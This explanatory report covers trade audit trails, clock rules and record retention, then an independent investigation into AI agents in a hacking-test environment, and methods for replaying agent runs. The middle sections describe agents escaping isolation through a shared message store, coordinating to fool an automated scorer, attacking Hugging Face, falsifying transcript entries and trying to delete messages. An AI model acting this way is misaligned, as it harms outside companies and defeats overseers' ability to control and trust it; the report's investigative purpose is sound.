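- Traders on exchange floors need not report spoken quotes, or spoken announcements of orders that they report in other ways, until 31 July 2030.
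- A broker can set up a connection so that every order sent through it carries a particular instruction, such as a ban on sending the order to another exchange. The order message itself does not contain the instruction. Since January 2026, only the receiving firm has had to report such settings.
- Brokers often combine several customers' orders into one large order. Where a broker's systems do not connect the customers' orders to the combined one, it need not report the link until January 2028.
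- When a trader asks several firms for a price electronically, the firms need not report answers that they would still have to confirm before trading.

The last waiver matters most for establishing what a trader knew. If one firm answered with $20.01 and the trader bought elsewhere at $20.04, the audit trail would contain the purchase but not the better price. The SEC decided that these answers were not worth the cost of collecting, since firms still report any order that follows and leads to a trade. That is reasonable for monitoring a whole market, but an investigator examining one trade would have to get the answers from the firms involved.

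### What people said before the trade

The CFTC requires swap dealers to keep the records needed to reconstruct their trades. A swap is a contract to exchange payments, such as a fixed interest rate for a variable one, and dealers negotiate many of them by phone or chat. The final contract contains the agreed price but not the quotes, warnings and instructions that preceded it.

CFTC Regulation 23.202 requires swap dealers to keep enough information for "a comprehensive and accurate trade reconstruction" of every swap. Dealers must keep all spoken and written communications about quotes, bids, offers, instructions and prices that lead to a swap, whether by phone, e-mail, chat or mobile device. They must record the time of each quote to the nearest minute, the terms and time of the trade, and later events such as confirmation. They must also be able to search these records by transaction and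 by counterparty.

The duty covers calls "that lead to" a swap, but a dealer cannot know at the start of a call whether it will end in one, so in practice the dealer has to record every call on which a swap might be agreed. MiFID II, the European Union's main law on financial markets, explicitly requires firms to record relevant calls and messages that are intended to result in a trade, even if no trade follows. This preserves evidence of offers that a trader heard and turned down.

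Regulation 23.202 does not give dealers a 72-hour deadline to reconstruct a trade, although companies that sell recording software often say they have one. The CFTC's general record-keeping rule, Regulation 1.31, requires firms to produce electronic records promptly on request but does not specify a number of hours. The 72-hour figure comes from commentary on the rule, though it may be a sensible target for a dealer to set itself.

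A bigger limit on reconstruction is how long dealers keep the records. They must keep most swap records until five years after the swap ends, but recordings of calls for only one year. A dealer in a ten-year swap may therefore delete the recording of the conversation that explains the terms after one year, even though it must keep the written terms for fifteen.

### Europe's order records and clocks

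Technical standard 24 of the EU's MiFID II requires each exchange or other trading venue to record the orders it receives, keep the records for at least five years, and give them to its national regulator on request. The EU has no central database like the Consolidated Audit Trail.

The record covers each new order, change, cancellation, rejection and fill. It includes codes for the client, for whoever made the investment decision and for whoever was responsible for carrying it out. If a computer program did either, the code identifies the program. The venue also numbers its events in ascending order, which helps investigators sort events with the same timestamp.

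Technical standard 25 set the accuracy limits for clocks from January 2018 until 2025, when the EU replaced it with a broader regulation that also covers firms that publish market data. All times refer to Coordinated Universal Time, the international reference.

| Who is recording, under standard 25 | Largest permitted clock error | Smallest unit of time recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Venue that processes an order within 1 millisecond | 100 microseconds | 1 microsecond |
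| Slower electronic venue | 1 millisecond | 1 millisecond |
| Firm using high-frequency trading | 100 microseconds | 1 microsecond |
| Firm using other automated trading | 1 millisecond | 1 millisecond |
| Firm trading by voice or negotiating each deal | 1 second | 1 second |

A European high-frequency firm's clock must therefore be 500 times as accurate as an American broker's. More accurate clocks cost more, and a few milliseconds make no difference for most customers' orders. But the American limit leaves investigators unable to settle some disputes, because they often cannot tell from the records which of two fast traders at different brokers acted first.

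Standard 25 also requires firms to document exactly where in their systems they apply timestamps and to check their compliance every year. Even when clocks are accurate, timestamps can be misleading if one firm stamps an order when it reaches the building and another stamps it after its software has processed it.

Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that the SEC wants to put the 50-millisecond and one-second limits on clock error into a federal rule. Firms would have to check their clocks before the market opens and again during the day, and keep the results for at least three years. An investigator could then replace the 50-millisecond margin with the error the firm measured on the day of the trade.

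### Storing records so that changes show

SEC Rule 17a-4 sets how long brokers must keep records and in what form. They must keep most records for three or six years, and business communications for three. From 1997, brokers that kept records electronically had to use write-once storage.

Brokers complained that this suited archives better than working databases. Many ran their business on one system and copied everything to a second one only to satisfy the rule. In October 2022 the SEC adopted an alternative, which took effect in January 2023. A broker may now use a system that allows changes if the system keeps a complete audit trail. The trail must record every change and deletion, when it happened and, where applicable, who made it. It must also let the broker re-create the original record.

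This resembles the transaction time of a bitemporal database. If a clerk corrects a customer's instruction from "sell" to "buy" after a trade, the broker must be able to show that the record read "sell" when the trader acted. Write-once storage can show this too, but only if the broker saved a copy before the correction.

The rule requires the audit trail to protect the authenticity and reliability of the record but lets the broker choose the method. It does not require a hash chain or an anchor with an outside party, so an administrator with enough access might be able to rewrite both a record and its history. The audit-trail alternative seems reasonable for everyday errors, since it preserves more detail about them, but it protects less against a dishonest insider than well-configured write-once storage does.

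### Which prices could the trader see?

FINRA's Rule 5310 requires brokers to give customers "best execution". A broker must use reasonable diligence to find the best market for an order, so that the price is as favourable as possible under the conditions at the time. To judge whether a broker met this standard, a reviewer has to reconstruct those conditions without using later information.

The reviewer usually starts with the times when the broker received the order, sent it on, and got it filled. The reviewer then finds the best price available anywhere at each of those times. For someone buying shares, this is the lowest offer on any exchange. The reviewer compares it with the price the customer got, allowing for the size of the order, since an offer to sell 100 shares cannot fill an order for 500.

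Suppose that another exchange was offering 500 shares at $20.02 when the broker sent the order in the earlier example. The customer paid $20.04 for 300 shares, so she lost $6. That is trivial for her, but the same loss a million times a year would cost the broker's customers $6 million. Whether the broker was at fault depends on whether it could have seen the better price, which may depend on its data feed.

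American brokers can use a consolidated feed, which combines the best quotes from all the exchanges. They can also buy direct feeds from individual exchanges, which usually arrive sooner and include more of the order book. So a trader using direct feeds may see a different best price from one using the consolidated feed at the same moment.

The exchange in the example has an accurate clock, which recorded the order's arrival at 10:15:00.131. From this, the reviewer estimates that the broker sent the order at 10:15:00.130. Suppose the other exchange posted its $20.02 offer at 10:15:00.129. If direct feeds delivered the offer in 0.3 milliseconds and the consolidated feed took 1.5 milliseconds, the broker could have seen it on a direct feed before sending the order, but not on the consolidated feed. An error of less than a millisecond in the estimated sending time could change this result, and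 the reviewer can't use the broker's own clock to refine the estimate because it may be off by 50 milliseconds.

The difference between feeds can be much larger when markets are under stress. The staff report found that during the crash of 2010, some quotes from the New York Stock Exchange reached the consolidated feed several seconds late. Some trading firms' software compared the two kinds of feed and stopped trading when the data didn't match. A reconstruction of that afternoon from one feed alone would leave out the discrepancies that this software detected.

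The best evidence would be a copy of the quotes the broker's routing software was using, saved with each decision. FINRA requires something close to this from alternative trading systems, which are private venues for trading shares. They must record the best national quotes when an order arrives and the feed those quotes came from. If the rules required the same of every broker that routes orders, reviewers would have to estimate much less.

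The Consolidated Audit Trail, by contrast, must still supply regulators with data from the consolidated feeds, but the SEC no longer requires it to link those data to orders. Since March 2026, its operator has also been allowed to delete consolidated options quotes, and the quotes of professional options dealers, after six months. A reviewer who examines an options trade more than six months later may need to buy the quotes from a commercial archive.

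Once the reviewer knows what the broker's feed contained, they still have to determine whether the broker should have used a better one. FINRA said in a 2015 notice that a firm that regularly uses direct feeds when it trades for itself should also use them for its customers' orders. A broker therefore can't defend a bad price by pointing out that its customer desk had a slower feed if its own traders regularly used a faster direct feed.

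### Messages that nobody recorded

Detailed rules about quotes and calls help only if people use the channels their firm records. In December 2021 the SEC and CFTC fined JPMorgan $200 million because its staff, including managers, had done business through WhatsApp and other messages on their personal phones, and the firm had kept no copies. Similar cases followed against well over a hundred firms. By January 2025 penalties had passed $3 billion, with more than $2 billion going to the SEC and about $1.2 billion to the CFTC.

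The SEC fined firms for failing to keep required records, and did not need to prove that the missing messages concealed fraud. In the JPMorgan case, it objected partly because the firm had often answered document requests in other investigations without searching employees' phones, so investigators had unknowingly worked from an incomplete record.

Such gaps are hard to find because the recorded channels look complete. Sometimes they contain hints of a gap, such as a chat that ends with "text me". Another firm may have kept its copy of the conversation. Otherwise the investigator has to ask the people involved for their phones, and they may have deleted the messages.

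Two SEC commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, criticised the campaign in September 2024. They argued that no firm can prevent every employee from sending a business message on a private phone, and wanted the agency to consider whether a firm had made a reasonable effort. They have a point, since a rule that nobody can obey perfectly gives firms little guidance about how much effort is enough. However, the early cases involved widespread use of private phones for business by managers who were supposed to enforce the policy. The SEC also imposed no penalty on at least one firm, the investment bank Qatalyst Partners, because it had reported and corrected its own lapses.

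### The audit trail's cost, privacy and control

The Consolidated Audit Trail took far longer to build than planned. The SEC approved the design in 2016, four years after adopting Rule 613, and the exchanges declared the system complete in July 2024, fourteen years after the crash. By then FINRA had retired the older Order Audit Trail System.

In 2016 the SEC expected the system to cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The initial 2025 budget was over $248 million. Much of the increase came from growth in trading data. The plan assumed 14.6 trillion records a year, but the system took in 154 trillion events in 2024. Options quotes alone rose from about 8.8 billion on a typical day in January 2017 to 243.8 billion by March 2025.

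Brokers also blame the CAT's cost overruns on how the exchanges ran it. Each exchange has a vote on the operating committee, but brokers have none. According to a letter from FINRA, four groups of related exchanges controlled 21 of the 27 votes. *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, by SIFMA, the trade association for brokers and banks, attributes the overruns to flaws in the CAT's governance and funding.

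Cuts to storage and processing brought the 2026 budget down to about $156 million. At 2024 volumes, that is roughly $1 per million events, which seems cheap, but it excludes what firms spend on reporting. As part of the cuts, the operator may now delete everything older than three years. Brokers must keep some of the same records for six years, so investigators of older cases will again depend on requests to individual firms.

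Privacy objections changed the system even more. The original plan would have put the name, address, birth date and social security number of every American who traded shares into one database. The American Securities Association, which represents regional financial firms, called it "a honeypot of sensitive investor information", and opponents have challenged it in court as an unconstitutional search. In 2020 the SEC let the exchanges leave out social security numbers, birth dates and account numbers, and in February 2025 it let them leave out Americans' names, addresses and years of birth. In January 2026 it made these changes permanent and allowed the deletion of the personal data already collected.

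Investigators have to ask brokers for names as a result, which slows them somewhat. But they need names in only a tiny fraction of cases, and a thief who stole the database would get trades without names. Storing events and identities separately seems better than the original design.

In July 2025 the federal appeals court in Atlanta struck down the funding model that the SEC had approved in 2023. According to *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*, it did so mainly because the SEC had not adequately justified letting exchanges pass their share of the costs on to brokers. In March 2026 the SEC approved a replacement that divides the cost of each trade equally between the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker. It bars exchanges from recovering their third through a new fee on members. Brokers stop paying under it after March 2028, and opponents have already challenged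 it in court.

On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to run the audit trail itself. *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026) reports that the proposal would repeal Rule 613 and have exchanges and brokers send substantially the same data directly to the agency or a contractor. Congress would pay for the system through the SEC's budget. SIFMA, FINRA and several large exchanges had supported public funding. The change would make one body responsible for both the system's scope and its cost, but the data would depend on the SEC's own security, and Randall notes that a lapse at the agency had recently exposed sensitive data. Firms have until 25 January 2027 to comment and must keep reporting under the existing rules in the meantime.

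## How well can a timeline be rebuilt from incomplete transcripts?

Trading firms know in advance which records a reconstruction will need, but people investigating an AI agent usually have only the records its operator happened to keep. The most thorough public attempt at such a reconstruction so far is probably the one for an incident at OpenAI in July 2026.

To test how well its models could exploit software flaws, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet, but about 1,200 of them discovered they could leave each other messages on a server that supplied software packages. Many had exercises that were impossible to solve as intended, and they used the messages to work out how to cheat. About 700 later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI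 models and datasets. The attack peaked on 11 July and ended on 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, and on 20 July OpenAI found evidence that they were its own.

Three researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI over three visits to study what the agents had done and why. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and, at unusual length, the weaknesses of their evidence.

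### Transcripts and messages

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts with the full chain of thought, which operators of commercial models seldom get. Each transcript covered one agent's run, and many were millions of tokens long. The investigators also had a copy that OpenAI made of the message store on 20 July. About 1.2 million of its entries began with the prefix the agents used for messages. Most of these were fragments of files that agents had split up to fit the store's length limit. After the fragments were reassembled, there were about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages.

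Neither the stored messages nor the transcripts were much use alone. Any agent that found the store could read the messages in it, but only a transcript could show that a message had entered a particular agent's context. The messages were also hard to understand without the transcripts around them. On their first two visits, the investigators thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. With more transcripts, they learned that it was an agent's name.

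### AI agents as analysts

One person reading full-time would need about thirty years to read all the transcripts, even if each were only a million tokens long. The investigators therefore delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. By the last visit, OpenAI was letting them process up to 400 million tokens a minute. They used roughly $400,000 of free credits, or about $300 per transcript.

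The AI analysts searched every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or deceiving people, and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators read many messages themselves, but they read only parts of the transcripts, usually those an analyst had picked out.

Wijk and colleagues caught several errors, some only after a while. One analyst overlooked a large amount of data when it prepared a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten hits, of which three to six were real. Wijk and colleagues expect other errors remain.

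Errors of judgement are harder to catch because the analysts tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and labelled the change as harmless diagnostics. The analyst's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had a second analyst review the case, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since other agents had approved the change.

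GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the incident, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them but were not confident that they would have noticed. Having another company's model repeat a sample of the searches would be a useful check, because it might make different mistakes and would have less reason to be lenient. Without AI, the investigators would have had to leave nearly all of the text unread in the six days they had. Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, calls this reliance on AI to investigate AI a paradox.

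Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company also used AI agents, which went through a log of more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions in hours, where people would have taken days. Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own machines. METR's researchers ran into similar filters until OpenAI gave them access to a model without the filters. A company that may one day have to investigate an attack should test in advance whether filters will stop its chosen model from analyzing the evidence.

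### Rebuilding the times

The transcripts gave an approximate start and end time for each run but no times for individual actions, which OpenAI said it could not recover in the time available. An investigator can still normally see that an agent read a message before it acted, because a transcript lists its entries in order. But the investigator needs times to compare agents with one another or with an outside log.

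The investigators rebuilt the times from tool results that happened to include the current date or time, such as the output of a date command or a reply from a web server. An AI analyst wrote a program to find these results. The program accepted a time only if it came from a suitable tool call, since transcripts also contain many dates from documents and old files. It rejected times that conflicted with the run's start and end or with the order of the transcript. For the early parts of some runs, the investigators also used the time at which the agent's first message appeared in the store.

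For actions between two known times, they assumed that every entry in the transcript took equally long. If an agent saw the time *t*₁ at entry *m* and *t*₂ at entry *n*, the estimate for entry *k* between them is

*t*(*k*) = *t*₁ + (*t*₂ − *t*₁) × (*k* − *m*)/(*n* − *m*).

Suppose an agent saw 14:00 at entry 200 and 14:10 at entry 240. That averages 15 seconds per entry, so the estimate for entry 210 is 14:02:30. But if entry 205 was a command that took eight minutes, the other entries took only about three seconds each, and the agent reached entry 210 at about 14:08:30, six minutes later than estimated.

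The investigators could not interpolate before the first known time or after the last. They extrapolated from nearby known times if at least four were available and fitted a steady pace. Otherwise, they used the run's approximate start or end.

They tested the method about 139,000 times by hiding one known time, estimating it from its neighbours and comparing the two. The median error was about 12 seconds, 90% of the estimates were within about a minute, and 99.8% were within five minutes. Almost 300 estimates were off by more than five minutes, the worst by about nine hours and the fifth worst by about 20 minutes.

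These figures probably overstate the method's accuracy, because known times come in clusters. Suppose an agent checks the clock 59 times in an hour while it fixes a fault, and then only once more, ten hours later. Nearly all the tests on that transcript come from the first hour, where a hidden time has neighbours about a minute away on either side. The tests barely cover the next ten hours, although the agent may have taken most of its actions then. The test also left out any known time that lacked a neighbour on one side, so it provides little evidence about accuracy at the beginnings and ends of runs. Hiding all the known times in an hour at once and then estimating them would be a harder and fairer test.

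OpenAI looked up the exact times of 20 actions. Ten were moments when the agent had seen a clock, and the program had read those times correctly to within a few seconds. The other ten fell between known times, and the program's estimates were right to within a few minutes. This is better evidence for ordinary actions, but ten is a small sample. If a quarter of all such estimates were badly wrong, a random sample of ten would still include none of the bad ones about 6% of the time.

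A timeline accurate to within a few minutes is enough to show how the attack spread. On the rebuilt timeline, about 20% of the agents using the messages were taking part in the attack early on 11 July, when one of them found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server. By the afternoon, over 90% had joined. But an error of a few minutes is too large to settle which of two agents made a discovery first when others could copy it within minutes. The timeline also placed one event before the message store existed. The investigators suspected that the entries were out of order, the time was far off, or an AI analyst had misread the event.

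A timeline can also show when something happened without showing why. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same time. The investigators guess that something external shut them down, but they did not examine the ends of those transcripts and do not know what it was.

### How much was missing

OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. On their second visit, the investigators tested how much of the attack this set covered. They drew 100 random messages from the store and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could find the writer of only three. A more careful search by OpenAI found six. OpenAI then repeated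 the test with about 300 messages clearly about the attack and concluded that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

The investigators had drafted two reports without seeing most of what happened. After they said so in the second draft, OpenAI invited them back and provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time OpenAI selected every ExploitGym run by the two models from the week of the incident that mentioned the message store's address. This rule is better than searching for known signs of a break-in, which mostly finds what the searcher already knew about.

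The investigators then drew another 100 messages. They traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and six more only to an agent, and could not trace one. The report's breakdown adds up to 101, so it seems to count one message twice. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the messages, and that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of the activity. With a sample of 100, the share of activity in the transcripts could plausibly be from about 86% to 97%.

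Most of the messages without a matching action fell into two kinds of gap. Some transcripts seemed to break off early, since their agents' messages kept appearing for up to three and a half hours afterwards. Others had lost a stretch in the middle when the agent's container, the isolated computer it worked in, was reset. A reset returned both the transcript and the agent's memory to an earlier point, but the agent's messages stayed in the store. One agent came across messages it could not remember sending. Unlike compaction, a reset removes text from the transcript as well as from the context, so an investigator with only the transcript would have no reason to think the agent had ever read the removed text.

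The investigators used a separate method to estimate that resets had erased 3% to 4% of what the agents did after finding the store. They first got 7.5% by taking the resets whose length they could judge and assuming the others were similar. They then roughly halved that figure for reasons that OpenAI redacted, so outsiders can't check the adjustment.

Tracing messages cannot reveal agents that only read messages, conversations held elsewhere, or messages that someone deleted. OpenAI estimates that the store held at least 95% of what agents wrote to each other on the package server, but some agents also exchanged files through outside services. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages and never saw one succeed. However, agents had gained administrator rights over the server by 19 July, and OpenAI did not copy the store until the next day. A digest of the store lodged with an outside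 party on 13 July would have shown whether any messages had been deleted.

### Falsified entries

More than 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had falsified. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that any agent did this on a large scale. Every case they found was a small, obvious test. They looked for subtler cases, and for agents that had falsified many entries to achieve a further goal, but found neither. If a few agents had hidden their falsifications completely, others would probably have partly succeeded, but the investigators found no partial successes. They also saw no messages in which agents reported succeeding, although they did not search for these thoroughly.

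METR could not rule out undetected falsification, because a good enough falsification would leave no trace in the transcript. Its searches were also not very sensitive. An early search for deception missed all the falsified entries, and a later search that found some still missed several known cases. METR's best argument is probably the absence of halfway cases, but it depends on those same searches.

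A hash chain would not have exposed these entries, but a separate record kept by the systems that the agents acted on might have.

### What the two companies' records added

Hugging Face had a record of that sort. Its technical timeline, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Much of the detail came from some of the agents' logs, which Hugging Face was lucky to find while shutting them out. The logs were on a third party's computer that the agents had taken over and used as a base. Hugging Face then matched them with logs from its own servers. It told Fortune (2026) that most of the actions failed, so a record of only the successful ones would have left out most of what the agents tried. The dated actions could also provide an outside check on the times that METR rebuilt.

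Hugging Face's records were less informative about motives. The company inferred that the agents had come to steal the solutions to their exercises, which was sensible given that it didn't have their chain of thought. The transcripts suggest that stealing solutions was a secondary aim. Many of the agents were already confident that their exercise had no solution, and they mainly hoped to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it.

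OpenAI's technical report covers the weeks on either side of METR's period. Agents had been leaving each other notes on the package server since May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the server as a message board. They advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that someone had taken over the server with administrator rights. They took it offline, and the tests resumed on a new server on 7 July. According to the report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand at the time how significant the messages were. A lawyer might say that OpenAI had notice of the messages from 27 June, whether or not anyone senior knew.

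The report also explains how identifiers in both companies' records showed that they were investigating the same incident. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had left in an outside storage account. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials after a break-in at Hugging Face, and that its investigation had also turned up the storage account and the name of OpenAI's server.

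METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, but OpenAI drew partly on METR's work and both reports rest on OpenAI's data, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. The reports also differ in places. Wijk and colleagues describe an agent that found two working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, while OpenAI counts fourteen.

### The terms of access

OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything they saw dated from 7 July or later. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to examine, mostly about what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they worked together or hid their actions. OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public. The private version of the report had over a hundred verbatim excerpts from the chain of thought, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version. The investigators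 paraphrased others.

Shortly before the work began, METR had set out what such an investigation needs. The left column below follows The Decoder's summary in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

| What METR asks for | What it got |
|---|---|
| The ability to run the models involved and reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | Nearly complete transcripts for 7–13 July, on the third visit |
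| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the scope |
| Ablation tests, which remove parts of the training data to see what changes | Outside the scope |

The missing model was the most serious gap. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had since shut down and encrypted, and OpenAI said that even its own researchers could not use it. This was a reasonable precaution after the model had broken into another company, but it meant that nobody could test an explanation by rerunning the model in the same situation.

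Critics called the investigation too small and narrow. It left out the agents' earlier use of messages and their later takeover of some of OpenAI's own systems, and it could not examine how training had produced the behaviour. Some disputed that it was independent, because OpenAI could redact the report, provided free computing and would decide whether to invite METR back.

Wijk and colleagues concede part of this. They say they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions and say that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to them. METR accepted no payment beyond the free credits. One of the investigators correctly replied that the causes of the behaviour were outside the agreed scope, but the critics object to that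 exclusion.

The arrangement depended on OpenAI's goodwill at every stage, as critics say, but the outsiders' test showed how incomplete the first set of transcripts was, and their requests led OpenAI to provide a much fuller one. Don't Worry About the Vase's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), a blog post that is scathing about OpenAI's conduct, describes OpenAI's report as mostly confirming what people already knew and METR's as far more revealing.

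METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead, or at least review, the investigation of the worst ones. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. The regulators who studied the 2010 market crash also needed months, even with the legal power to demand records.

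## Can an agent's run be replayed after the fact?

"Replay" can mean looking through the stored steps again, rerunning only the agent's software with the model's recorded outputs, or rerunning the model itself. The investigators at OpenAI could read nearly all of the agents' transcripts, but they could not rerun the research model behind most of them.

| Kind of replay | What runs | What it can establish about the invoice agent | What it cannot establish |
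|---|---|---|---|
| Viewing the record | Nothing | The order of the recorded steps | Anything the log left out |
| Re-running the software | The agent's software, supplied with recorded model outputs and tool results | Which text the software sent to the model in the payment call | Why the model ordered the payment |
| Re-running the model | The model, on the recorded context | How often the model orders the payment, given that context | What the model did the first time |

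Companies that sell or publish recording tools use the word "replay" loosely. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an open-source recorder with five replay modes, three of which only read the record. One of those three, called "exact", only reports whether a run meets the conditions for an exact repeat, such as a random seed on every call.

Akka, a software company, claims in *How do you reconstruct what an agent knew when it decided?* that replaying its journal of events rebuilds exactly what an agent held when it made a decision. This technique, called event sourcing, can recover whatever state the software recorded. But Akka masks personal data before writing an event, so the rebuilt state could lack an account number that the agent saw.

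### Re-running the software

When NovaFabric re-runs an agent's software, it intercepts each supported call to the model or a tool and returns the recorded answer. By default, it stops with an error if the software makes a call that has no recorded answer or leaves a recorded answer unused. Without this rule, the replay could diverge from the original run and still appear to succeed.

If the operator kept the old software, the model's outputs and the tool results, an investigator can feed those outputs and results back through the software to recover a context that nobody saved. The software should assemble the same requests as before, so the investigator can see whether the supplier's warning was still in the payment call. This method can't reproduce changes that the provider made to the context on its own servers.

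A strict replay is less useful for testing a fix. Suppose engineers change the invoice agent's software so that it fetches the account number again just before paying. The recording contains no response to the extra fetch, so the replay stops there. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) likewise argues that a fixed list of recorded responses is not enough for agents that make new queries, and that the experiment needs a rule for calls that match none of them.

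The investigator also has to make sure the replay doesn't pay the fraudster again. NovaFabric blocks unrecorded tool calls that could change something, unless the user permits them. It reports network connections but doesn't block them, so it's safer to run the replay on an isolated machine without the bank password.

### Re-running the model

Only a rerun of the model can show whether its behaviour was typical. Anthropic used reruns to study incidents in which its models had broken into real companies' systems during hacking tests. In one incident, an internal research model recognised the name of a real company and stopped attacking it. Anthropic restarted the model from that point many times, letting it take up to ten actions each time. The model stopped the attack in only 5.5% of the reruns.

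The reruns suggest that the model stopped partly by luck. Someone who had read only the transcript might have concluded that it reliably stops when it recognises a real target. Anthropic acknowledges that the model might still have stopped later in many of the other runs, since ten actions is a small part of a run of over 1,300.

Reruns vary partly because the software normally picks each token at random, weighted by the probabilities that the model calculates. Setting the "temperature" to zero makes the software always pick the most likely token. Even then, hosted models often give different outputs for the same input.

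### Why the same input can give different output

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. It rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and it rounds 1,000 + 8 to 1,010.

A language model performs billions of additions for every token. To save time, servers process many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chip splits up each sum. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, identifies this as the main reason that hosted models give varying answers, since the batch size changes with the number of other people using the server. The calculations give identical results when repeated on the same batch,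 which contradicts a popular explanation that answers vary because a chip's parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order.

The rounding differences are tiny and usually don't change which token is most likely. But when two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can reverse their order, and the model then generates every later token from different text.

Thinking Machines demonstrated this by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The runs produced 80 distinct answers, which were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". The researchers then replaced the calculations with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were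 identical.

Before the fix, the most common answer appeared only 78 times in 1,000 runs, so a rerun had at most a 7.8% chance of reproducing any given earlier answer. A changed word can matter more for an agent than for a chatbot, because it may lead to a different search, which puts different text into the context for every later step.

The fix slows the server down. In a test with a smaller model, a batch of 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of two repeatable versions.

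*Causal Agent Replay* (2026), a method for tracing the causes of agents' failures, assumes that reruns can differ from the original run. It measures and reports how often they take the same action as the original. An investigator should do the same, because a single rerun that ends differently proves almost nothing.

### Progress on repeatable runs

Two popular programs for running models, vLLM and SGLang, have since added modes meant to give repeatable results. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested four configurations of these modes by comparing the raw scores a model gives to every possible next token. They varied the batch, how the server divided up the prompt, and whether it reused work from earlier requests. They also compared scores calculated while the model was writing with scores calculated from the finished text.

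Three of the four configurations gave identical scores in all 784 comparisons with Llama 3.1 8B, but all four had mismatches in every kind of test with Gemma 3 4B. A "deterministic" setting in an operator's configuration is therefore a reason to try an exact rerun, but it doesn't guarantee that the rerun will match. Qin and colleagues' own program, Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and they proved that it should under stated assumptions. However, it is slower than the standard modes of vLLM and SGLang.

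Vosti's guarantee applies to one fixed setup, but a provider may have replaced its chips by the time an investigation starts. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) made different chips add numbers in the same order. In their tests, the parts of the model that do most of the arithmetic gave identical results on three generations of Nvidia hardware, though results from the other parts could still differ.

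An alternative, *LLM-42* (2026), generates text the fast way, regularly checks it against a repeatable calculation, and redoes any part that doesn't match. Only requests that need repeatability require the extra computation, so a company could use it when an agent is about to move money and skip it when the agent is sorting newsletters.

Often an investigator only needs to confirm which model produced a transcript, which doesn't require an exact replay. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that gives the model the original text and checks, at each position, which token it would have picked with the same random seed. Since every check starts from the recorded text, a mismatch at one token can't affect the rest. When the model was the right one, over 98% of tokens matched. The method could detect a cheaper, compressed version of the model almost perfectly within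 300 tokens. It requires the seed, however, which few operators are likely to have.

### Recomputing the model's internal state

A model's activations are the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They are the most direct record of what the model was doing, but operators almost never store them. An investigator may be able to recompute them, because a model has no memory between calls. Its activations depend only on the tokens it received and wrote, its weights (the numbers set by training), and the software and hardware that did the arithmetic.

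Random sampling is not an obstacle here. It affected which tokens the model wrote, and those are already in the record.

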